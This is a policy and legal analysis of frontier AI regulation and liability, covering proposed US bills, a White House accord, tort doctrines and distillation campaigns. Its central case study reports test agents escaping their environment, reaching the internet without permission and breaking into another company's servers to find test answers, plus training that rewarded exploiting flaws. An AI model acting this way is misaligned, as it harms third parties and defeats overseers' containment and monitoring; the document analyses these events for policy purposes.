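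It is hard to decide what evidence is enough. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article in favour of licensed private verifiers, argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet and that nobody can say when a developer has tested enough to call a system safe. A regulator without a reliable test may approve almost everything, or refuse for reasons it can't explain well. A deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal would help with poorly explained refusals, but wouldn't stop a regulator from approving almost everything.

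A rule requiring approval before release would have changed little on August 6, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, because Astra was not on sale and there was no release to suspend. The rule would have mattered on September 3, because OpenAI would have needed approval to release the model. In the four weeks between, the rule would not by itself have protected the weights or limited what staff did with the model.

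### A power to block after a finding

The FRONTIER Act relies instead on outside verifiers and a power to intervene. In the June draft, the verifiers would monitor risk continuously and report at least twice a year to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. According to FAI, the July bill went further and would let an official suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. Under that bill, the government could in principle have stopped work on Astra in August, while the model was still inside OpenAI.

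Under a blocking system, developers of harmless models do not have to wait for permission, and a small regulator can concentrate on the few models that worry the verifiers. Lawmakers also need less foresight. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, whom Capitol Releases quotes in support of the July bill, argued that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them would not work for a technology that moves faster than any law. He preferred a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

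But the government has to hear about the danger in time. If a verifier filed a twice-yearly report on July 1, the next might not be due until the end of December, almost five months after OpenAI's discovery. An incident report could come sooner. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the June draft, unlike the state laws, did not require actual harm for an event to count as a critical safety incident. That definition would cover more near misses, though a test result would still be hard to classify as an incident.

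The July bill removed one reason for companies to report vaguely. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the bill exempted assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests and let developers keep sensitive material from the public while giving the regulator unredacted copies.

### The court test in Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft contains a much narrower power to block. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who find such a risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment.

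Commerce then has to petition a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the department must make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's, and that the judge decides every question "without deference" to either.

If an outside evaluator had started work on Astra on August 6 and taken two weeks, Commerce would have heard by August 23, leaving it 11 days to write, file and win a case before the release. It would probably have lost anyway, because in early August OpenAI knew only that it couldn't rule out a Critical level of ability, and it is hard to show that a model still held inside a company is an imminent threat to more than 50 people.

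Still, Anthropic had good reasons to want a judge involved after the June order against Fable 5, which no court ruled on. Anthropic's draft would make the government present its evidence to an independent judge before halting a model. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) reports that the draft would also stop other federal agencies from halting frontier models on their own, and connects this to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. If an administration had to go through a court, it would find it much harder to use a safety power to punish a company it disliked.

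Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. American judges normally weigh the harms on both sides before granting an injunction, so this would be easy to fix. His more serious objection is that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

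The evaluators are another weak point. They could certify themselves, developers could pay them, and Commerce might never set standards for their work. Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft forbids payment that depends on the results, but a developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time.

Hashim says the draft improves on the July FRONTIER bill in its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. On the day a model is found to be more capable than expected, security rules could well matter more than a power to block.

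Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the draft bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's explanation that the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing AI development were too new to turn into legal language. Mowshowitz accepts that a company won't circulate its ideal bill, but considers it a bad sign that Anthropic's starting point was so weak.

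A court test would work better in two stages. Evidence that a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability could justify a hold of perhaps 14 days, and Commerce would need to meet the harder test only to extend the hold. The company would still get its hearing, but it could not deploy the model further in the meantime.

An unexpectedly capable model from a small company could also fall outside Anthropic's proposal. In the June policy framework behind the draft, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Huxiu counts five such companies. Anthropic said a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

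### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before staff use them and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would have tested Mythos Preview before Anthropic's staff started using it. Evaluators on site could also see a worrying result without waiting for the company to report it, which would make a reporting deadline less important. This addresses the notice problem better than anything in the state laws. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups had asked Senate leaders for independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment.

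Evaluators who work beside a company's researchers every day may come to share their view of what is safe. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce this risk, but they would have to keep learning unfamiliar systems, and few people have the right skills.

The bill also includes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could presumably use this authority within hours, while a court might need weeks. But "immediate" raises much the same difficulty as "imminent" in Anthropic's draft. On August 6, the Secretary's ability to act would have depended on how well OpenAI had contained Astra, which outsiders could not easily judge at that point.

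### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

CAISI could also require companies to set and stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could require set levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Under a limit on growth, an unexpected jump in capability can itself be a violation. Suppose a company agrees that its models' scores on an agreed index of ability will rise by no more than 10 points a quarter, and a new checkpoint scores 16 points higher. The company has exceeded its limit even if the model is still below every capability threshold, so it has to respond before the model becomes dangerous.

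A limit on how fast AI models improve is hard to enforce because improvement is hard to measure precisely. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview improved at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate. If the limit had been three times that rate, these estimates could not have shown whether the company had broken it. Limits on inputs such as computing power are easier to check in advance, but they miss jumps that come from better training methods.

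Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency orders would be available almost immediately. Anthropic had only just launched Claude Opus 4 eighteen months before the sponsors published their draft, and every later case in this report has happened since that launch. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, but it could receive a confidential notice, or make a company isolate its weights and keep its access logs, without new standards, so Congress could start those duties at once.

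### Liability for a model's own actions

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a company told a model to solve a test problem and the model broke into someone else's server to get the answer, the company would have to pay the server's owner. The rule fits that kind of harm much better than an attack a customer deliberately directs.

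This would change a developer's behaviour more if the victim did not also have to prove carelessness. A developer that had failed to notice its model's hacking ability would then pay as much as one that knew about it, so it would have a financial reason to test thoroughly and contain its models before discovering any such ability. The bill's civil penalties, by contrast, punish violations of the safety rules and needn't compensate anyone.

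### The White House accord

The administration has instead relied on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies and President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

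None of these deadlines depends on a model's capabilities. Under them, a company that discovered a dangerous capability on January 10 would not have to tell the government, isolate the weights or delay a release by any particular date. A company that missed a deadline would be breaking a promise, not a law. Two weeks before the signing, ARI and its allies had warned senators that companies' earlier voluntary commitments on transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

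The auditors could still help when a model proves more capable than its developer expected, if they can see test results for unreleased models and their contracts require them to report new capabilities to the government. The January standards could call for both. Without such terms, a company could hire an auditor to check only whether staff follow its written procedures, and the auditor might never learn what the model can do.

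## The Hugging Face breach and liability for earlier training

An auditor hired under the White House accord might help prevent future accidents but would not help people who have already been harmed. American courts will mostly have to use general law to decide who pays, because no federal statute specifically covers harm that a model causes during training or testing. OpenAI provided an example of such harm in July 2026.

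### What OpenAI saw, and when

While OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on July 21, five days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

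The weeks before the breach matter at least as much for liability as the breach itself. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Here, "agent" means one running copy of a model working on a task.

| Date | What OpenAI could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn how serious this was |
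| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4–8 | Agents' activity knocked out an internal service | The security team rebuilt the service, and testing resumed |
| July 10–12 | OpenAI did not notice the agents breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity on its own network | Staff began stopping the tests |

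On the same day, OpenAI conceded in its technical report, quoted by Axios, that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its blog post that they "should" have. The blog post's wording would help a plaintiff more, because it suggests that OpenAI ought to have responded earlier.

### How far the ability was a surprise

The breach only partly illustrates a capability that nobody knew about in advance. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, as High for cybersecurity. It had also switched off the usual filters to measure the most the models could do. A company that runs such a test can hardly argue that it never considered that its models might be good at hacking.

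OpenAI knew less about how far that ability extended. The models found and combined previously unknown flaws in real systems, and agents that were supposed to work separately shared what they found. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI first assigned that level in September, to Astra.

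The models' conduct was the other surprise, though OpenAI had some warning of that too. It acknowledges that models have cheated on tasks for at least a decade. Cheating by breaking into another company was new for OpenAI, but Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* describes a similar accident at Xbow, a company whose agents probe clients' systems for weaknesses. Seven months earlier, Xbow had forgotten to switch on its guardrails in a lab test, and its agent stole credentials and explored the target's accounts. Xbow disclosed this the day after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, so OpenAI could not have learned from Xbow's disclosure.

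### The lawsuit and the investigations

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without permission, and isn't asking for damages. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which doesn't allow private plaintiffs to recover damages. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

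LASST was not hacked, so it first has to show that it has a right to sue. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to respond to the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), but LASST will have to show that it spent staff time or money on more than the lawsuit.

Knowledge is harder to prove. California's computer-access law forbids knowingly entering a system without permission, and the security expert Marcus Hutchins stressed this requirement in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes two ways LASST hopes to meet it: the complaint alleges that the agents knew, and also that employees or officers knew or were wilfully blind.

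Some evidence supports the first claim, since one agent wrote in its reasoning that the intrusion was "arguably unauthorized". But it would be a big step for courts to attribute a program's reasoning to its owner as they attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer. The evidence about what the staff knew is more conventional but probably too thin. In May and June they learned that agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's own network, but that doesn't show they knew the agents would enter someone else's.

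California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers such as OpenAI from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether its conduct caused it.

Hugging Face would be a much more natural plaintiff, but it did not join. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not planning to sue, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he instead asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

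State officials have been more aggressive. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24 under the state's consumer protection laws. Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, also served a subpoena, as reported in November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general, who had served a subpoena about a month earlier, said in a statement that developers are responsible for cyberattacks "during model testing and development" as well as after release (quoted in Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

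### Training, storing, testing and carrying on

A claim about a dangerous model can concern four different acts, and it is easy to blur them.

Training a model rarely hurts anyone by itself, so a victim would have to show that carelessness in the training led to the later harm. OpenAI found that one of its training runs had rewarded agents for getting answers by exploiting flaws, which may have made the research model more likely to do so in July. But OpenAI found this after the breach, with monitors it had improved using what the breach taught it.

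A developer that stores model weights badly may be liable for harm done by someone who steals them, though no one stole weights in July. American courts sometimes reject the defense that the thief caused the harm when theft was the very danger the owner should have guarded against. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), a group of young men started a contractor's unattended bulldozer and then couldn't stop it, and California's Supreme Court let the victims recover from the contractor. Model weights also attract intruders, and stopping the use of stolen weights is harder than stopping a bulldozer.

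OpenAI's testing was the main issue in the Hugging Face breach. Turning off a model's refusals is a reasonable way to find out what it can do, since a developer that left them on might miss a dangerous ability. But turning them off makes containment more important. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It later concluded that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

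Continuing after a discovery is the easiest of the four to condemn, because the developer then has a specific warning and can choose whether to go on. OpenAI had warnings about its agents' conduct in May and June, although it did not yet know the full extent of their ability.

### Negligence and published forecasts

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

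Whether someone owes a legal duty is usually a simple question when their conduct creates a risk of physical injury or property damage, but it is much harder when the loss is only financial. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover lost income after a huge gas leak drove away their customers. The same rule could prevent Hugging Face from recovering its investigation and repair costs, unless it persuaded a court that the intruders had damaged its property. The computer-access law lets a victim recover the cost of checking its systems, but a claim under that law would again raise the issue of knowledge.

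Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, so a victim need not show that the developer predicted the exact sequence of events. Reasonable care depends on how likely and how serious the harm seemed, and on how burdensome it would have been to prevent. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

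A published forecast can make a company's weak security harder to defend. Suppose a company could have stored its weights properly for an extra $2 million. The chance of a theft was 6%, and a thief with a dangerous model would do $500 million in damage. If the company had forecast a 30% chance that the model would be dangerous, the expected loss was 0.30 × 0.06 × $500 million, or $9 million, and it should have spent the money. If it had good reason to put that chance at 1%, the expected loss was only $300,000, and ordinary storage was defensible.

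Similarly, a company that has published a threshold like OpenAI's Critical level would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a model attacking a network. Judges generally treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires rather than as the legal standard, so breaking a cautious policy doesn't automatically make the company negligent.

Companies may respond by publishing vaguer forecasts. The EU's Code of Practice limits this among its signatories by requiring them to give estimates with reasons. Elsewhere, making no forecast protects a developer less than it might expect, because negligence covers what it should have known, and a jury may ask why it made no forecast.

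Improvements made after an accident get more protection. Federal courts and California's courts don't allow them as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. OpenAI's stricter rules in August are therefore poor evidence that its July rules were careless. Courts disagree about how far this protection extends to a company's written analysis of what went wrong.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

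Some activities make a person liable however careful they were. Blasting is the standard example. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, this rule covers activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 that training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities and goals should count as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers liable for the harm it causes even if they had taken reasonable care. Nobody yet knows how to make such a model reliably safe, so even careful developers impose a risk on everyone else. Under negligence law, victims would bear that risk, and juries would have to judge technical precautions that experts still dispute.

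By OpenAI's own account, monitoring that it already had the means to build would have caught the agents in time. That suggests ordinary carelessness, which makes the July breach a weaker example for this theory than it appears. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the appeals judge Richard Posner considered a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railway tank car. He thought care could have prevented the leak, and therefore saw no need for strict liability. Weil's argument is stronger for a model that gets past every known safeguard. Even then, the rule would cover only physical harm and would not make a developer pay for an unforeseeable risk.

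### Products sold before anyone knew

Product liability usually applies only to products that someone sold or otherwise supplied. It would be of little use to Hugging Face, because the research model was not for sale. People harmed by a model on the market could have a claim, although American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

New Jersey's Supreme Court gave two quite different answers on whether manufacturers are liable for hazards that nobody knew about at the time of sale. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers harmed by asbestos sued manufacturers that had sold it without a warning. The companies argued that the danger had been undiscoverable, but the court did not allow that defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost through their prices, that liability would encourage safety research, and that juries would be confused by arguments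 about what scientists could have known decades earlier.

Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a woman sued over an antibiotic that had discoloured her teeth when she was a child. The same court now asked whether the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of the danger when it distributed the drug, and confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But the court held the company to an expert's knowledge and made it prove that the information had not been available. It also required the company to warn as soon as reasonably feasible after it learned more.

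Most American courts judge warnings by the knowledge of the time, as the court did in *Feldman*. California courts ask whether a risk was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available. This test suits drugs and asbestos better than AI models, because independent scientists can study a drug on the market. Often nobody outside the company can test a model before release, so what was "knowable" depends on what the developer's own tests could have shown. The *Feldman* court's decision to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer seems right here.

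Many states also recognise a duty to warn after sale. Under the *Restatement*'s version, a seller must warn if:

- it knows or should know of a substantial risk
- it can identify the people to warn, who probably don't know already
- it can reach them, and they can act on the warning
- the risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can email a warning to every customer within an hour. The warning helps if the customers themselves are in danger, for instance because an agent might delete their files. It doesn't protect the victims of a customer who wants to hack a hospital, and it could even alert that customer to what the model can do. To protect those victims, the developer needs to restrict the model. Yet the *Restatement* requires a recall only if a government orders one or the seller has started one voluntarily. A victim would probably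 do better to argue that the developer was negligent again each day it kept offering the model without restrictions after the discovery.

### The new European rules

The EU has been more willing to treat software like any other product. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It covers AI systems, including those that customers use over the internet. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but they don't have to prove carelessness. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

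Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. As a company, Hugging Face could not have used the directive even if the breach had happened later and involved a product on sale.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect undiscoverable. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the previous directive, that this test is objective and depends on the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the particular manufacturer knew. A developer that used weak elicitation could not rely on its poor results if a better method was available.

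The defence also has to hold for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. If nobody could have discovered a dangerous flaw in a hosted model in January, but new testing methods made it discoverable in March, the developer could use the defence for harm in February but probably not for harm in April. The developer also usually cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared only after the launch, if the cause was its own update or its failure to supply one needed for safety.

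The directive lets countries remove even this defence. They may keep existing rules that make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, and may add new ones for particular types of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence generally, while Spain, for example, excluded it for medicines and food. The same claim could therefore succeed in Finland but fail in a country that allows the defence.

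### When a new statute can reach old conduct

If Congress thinks existing law is too weak, it can change the rules for future harm. Applying new rules retroactively to models that companies have already trained is harder.

The Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, so Congress could not pass a law in 2027 making it a crime to have trained a particular model in 2026. The ban can also cover a civil penalty if it is punitive enough in purpose or effect.

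For other civil laws, the first obstacle is interpretation. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), an employee sought damages for sexual harassment under a statute that Congress passed after the harassment. The Supreme Court refused to apply the statute because it presumes that a law does not attach new legal consequences to completed events unless Congress clearly says that it does. An AI liability law that did not specify dates would therefore almost certainly not cover earlier harm.

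Congress has a lot of freedom to make companies compensate people harmed by past conduct, if the law clearly says so. *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976) upheld a law requiring coal companies to pay benefits to miners with black lung disease, including some who had left the industry before the law existed. The Court considered this a rational way to make those who had profited from the miners' work bear its costs. But it said it would hesitate to justify such a law as a way to assign blame or to deter conduct that had already happened.

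*Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998) shows that there is a limit to retroactive liability, but not clearly where it lies. Congress had made a company pay for retired miners' healthcare more than 25 years after the company left coal mining. Five justices struck this down. Four called it an unconstitutional taking of property because the burden was severe, disproportionate and impossible to anticipate. The fifth, Anthony Kennedy, rejected the takings argument and relied on due process. A developer that has published a warning about its own model would struggle to claim that it could not have anticipated liability.

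The Superfund law of 1980, known as CERCLA, is probably the best legal model for AI. It makes companies pay to clean up hazardous waste they dumped before it was passed, even if the dumping was legal and they took care. Courts have repeatedly upheld this, partly because the old waste keeps causing harm. Stored model weights also remain dangerous for as long as someone holds them. A new law could require a developer to secure every copy it still has, and it would not be retroactive in any serious sense because it would govern what the developer does from then on. The comparison fails for stolen weights, because a company cannot recover every copy of a file the way it can dig up a leaking barrel.

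### Three harms under each rule

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on January 10, 2027. It has published a forecast giving a 30% chance that the model would cross the company's cyber threshold. The model has crossed it, but nobody knows yet. On February 1 the company starts selling access to the model in America and Europe.

On February 20 a thief copies the weights from badly protected storage and uses them to shut down a hospital, injuring patients. On March 5 the model escapes from a test and costs a cloud company $8 million in repairs. The developer discovers the crossing on March 20 but keeps the model on sale with no new safeguards. On April 15 a customer uses it to attack a heating network, bursting pipes and ruining people's homes. In June, Congress passes a law making developers pay for harm from such models, including harm that has already happened.

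| Rule | Theft before discovery | Accident in testing | Misuse after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Good claim if better storage was worth its cost | Carelessness likely, but the loss may be purely financial | Strongest claim |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Uncertain, because better security might have stopped it | Closest fit, but needs physical damage | Uncertain, because a customer chose to attack |
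| American product liability | Weak, because the company never supplied the thief's copy | None, because the test copy was not a product on sale | Possible, if software counts as a product |
| EU directive | Doubtful, for the same reason as in America | None, because the victim is a company | Possible for European homeowners |
| The June statute | Available if the text is clear, but open to challenge | The same | The same, with the weakest excuse for the developer |

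The forecast affects the first column most. With a well-founded forecast of 1%, the hospital's patients would probably lose in negligence. The homeowners' claim would hardly change, because the company had discovered the danger by April. The defence for undiscoverable defects would fail against the homeowners in Europe because the developer had discovered the problem while it still controlled the model.

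The cloud company can point to the clearest accident, but it may still recover nothing because it lost money rather than property. The SAFE AI Act's clause on models' unintended actions would help the company if Congress writes the clause to cover financial losses.

### Does liability discourage testing?

If the homeowners have the best case because the developer knew, a cynical developer may decide it is better not to know. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, made this argument about chemicals in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). Victims usually need scientific evidence to win, and manufacturers are best placed to produce it but can avoid doing so by not testing.

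The economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1992 when liability gives a company reason to test for danger. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, so it gains from testing whenever the test costs less than the harm it would prevent. Negligence creates a similar incentive only if courts ask what the company would have known after reasonable testing. If they ask only what it actually knew, ignorance is a defence, and testing can expose the company to liability it would otherwise avoid.

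This is a good reason to prefer a "should have known" standard to one that depends on actual knowledge, and it supports Weil's case for strict liability. But Shavell's model assumes that victims can trace the harm to the company and that the company can pay for it. A hospital may never find out which AI model an attacker used. If the developer's test results are the only evidence that a model was dangerous, testing can still increase the damages the developer expects to pay.

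The other assumption fails for the disasters that worry people most, because no company could pay for $1 trillion in damage. Weil therefore proposes compulsory insurance, as well as punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, even if the company acted without malice. If a practice has a 10% chance of causing a small accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected cost of the disaster is $100 million. Since the small accident has only a one in ten chance of happening, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages when it does to make the company bear that expected cost.

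The Hugging Face breach is close to the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but American law would have to change a lot before a court could award the punitive damages he proposes. Most states require malice or recklessness for such damages, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of more than nine times the actual loss will rarely be constitutional. On a $5 million loss, that would normally cap punitive damages at about $45 million.

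In a more cautious 2024 RAND report on American law, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey found that developers already face substantial liability if they fail to take adequate precautions, although nobody can predict confidently how courts in different states will apply the existing rules. That uncertainty encourages some caution, but it also makes it hard for developers to know how much is enough. In another 2024 article, Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung treated tort law as a useful addition to regulation but a poor replacement for it. This seems the most sensible position, because a lawsuit comes after the harm, and nobody could have sued OpenAI on August 6 over what Astra might do.

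### Protection for developers that test

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Several proposals exist for AI, but few address the accident in testing:

- Dean Ball, whose criticism of the GPT-5.6 review came up earlier, proposed in 2025 that developers certified by private bodies should get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This would help only with the April attack.
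- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their tools. They would have to publish documentation, and update it within 30 days of discovering a new way in which the model fails.
- Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 that companies promise not to sue or ban independent researchers who test their models in good faith. It protects the outside testers rather than the company.

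Environmental law is a closer match. Since 2000 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the penalty for a company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60 days. The waiver doesn't cover repeated violations or ones that caused serious harm.

An AI version could protect a developer from penalties for failing to predict an ability if it tested seriously, contained the tests, isolated the weights at once and told the regulator within a few days. It could also prevent the mere fact that the developer ran a test from being used against it in court. The protection should end if the developer carries on as before. In the hypothetical case, the developer would lose it soon after March 20.

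Compensation for victims should stay outside any such bargain. The cloud company did not choose to take part in the test, and a rule that made it bear its own losses would make careless testing cheaper. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August demanded too much, at least if their letter is taken literally. They told OpenAI to stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. But OpenAI was also using those tests to find out what its models could do. Requiring it to run them only with monitoring and no route to the internet would have dealt with the danger and let OpenAI keep learning from them.

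## Checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and distilled copies

A developer can isolate and monitor its own model and still have no control over models that other companies train on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of training models on Claude's answers, obtained through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges to them: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

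Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies, it says, went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Any single request could look harmless. DeepSeek, for example, asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces material for teaching another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

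Anthropic's later figures are much larger. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reviewed eight months of misuse. 93.5 The Lloyd reports that Anthropic now attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that seven Chinese laboratories were involved and that Moonshot accounted for more than 23 million exchanges. Anthropic also said that Moonshot had silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as coming from its Kimi model.

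None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. China's commerce ministry has rejected American officials' claims of industrial-scale distillation as baseless in fact and law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In that response, the ministry did not address Anthropic's figures in detail.

The figures measure how much the laboratories collected, but not how much their models gained from it. All seven campaigns targeted Claude models on general release rather than Mythos, so they are not evidence that anyone copied Anthropic's best hacking model. But the three companies named in February sought coding, reasoning and tool use, and Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with general improvement in much the same areas. A laboratory could therefore gain some hacking ability without asking Claude to hack.

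### How much ability carries over

When a developer discovers that a model has crossed a threshold, the law has to specify which related models share its legal status. These related models differ a lot in how much of the dangerous ability they are likely to have.

Earlier checkpoints raise the same problem as models derived from the final one. The AI Security Institute's results for two Mythos Preview checkpoints suggest that a few weeks of training can make a real difference in ability. The developer can test older checkpoints in the same way, but it should first give each one the finishing training that the final model had. Otherwise a checkpoint may score badly only because it has not learned to follow instructions. If ability rises steadily during training, the developer can find the first of 64 checkpoints that crosses the threshold in about six tests, by testing the middle checkpoint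 and then repeatedly halving the range.

Later training runs on the same base model will probably preserve or increase the ability, but the model's behaviour can improve or worsen. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its conduct but kept the base model for later versions. Each of those versions needs new tests of both ability and behaviour.

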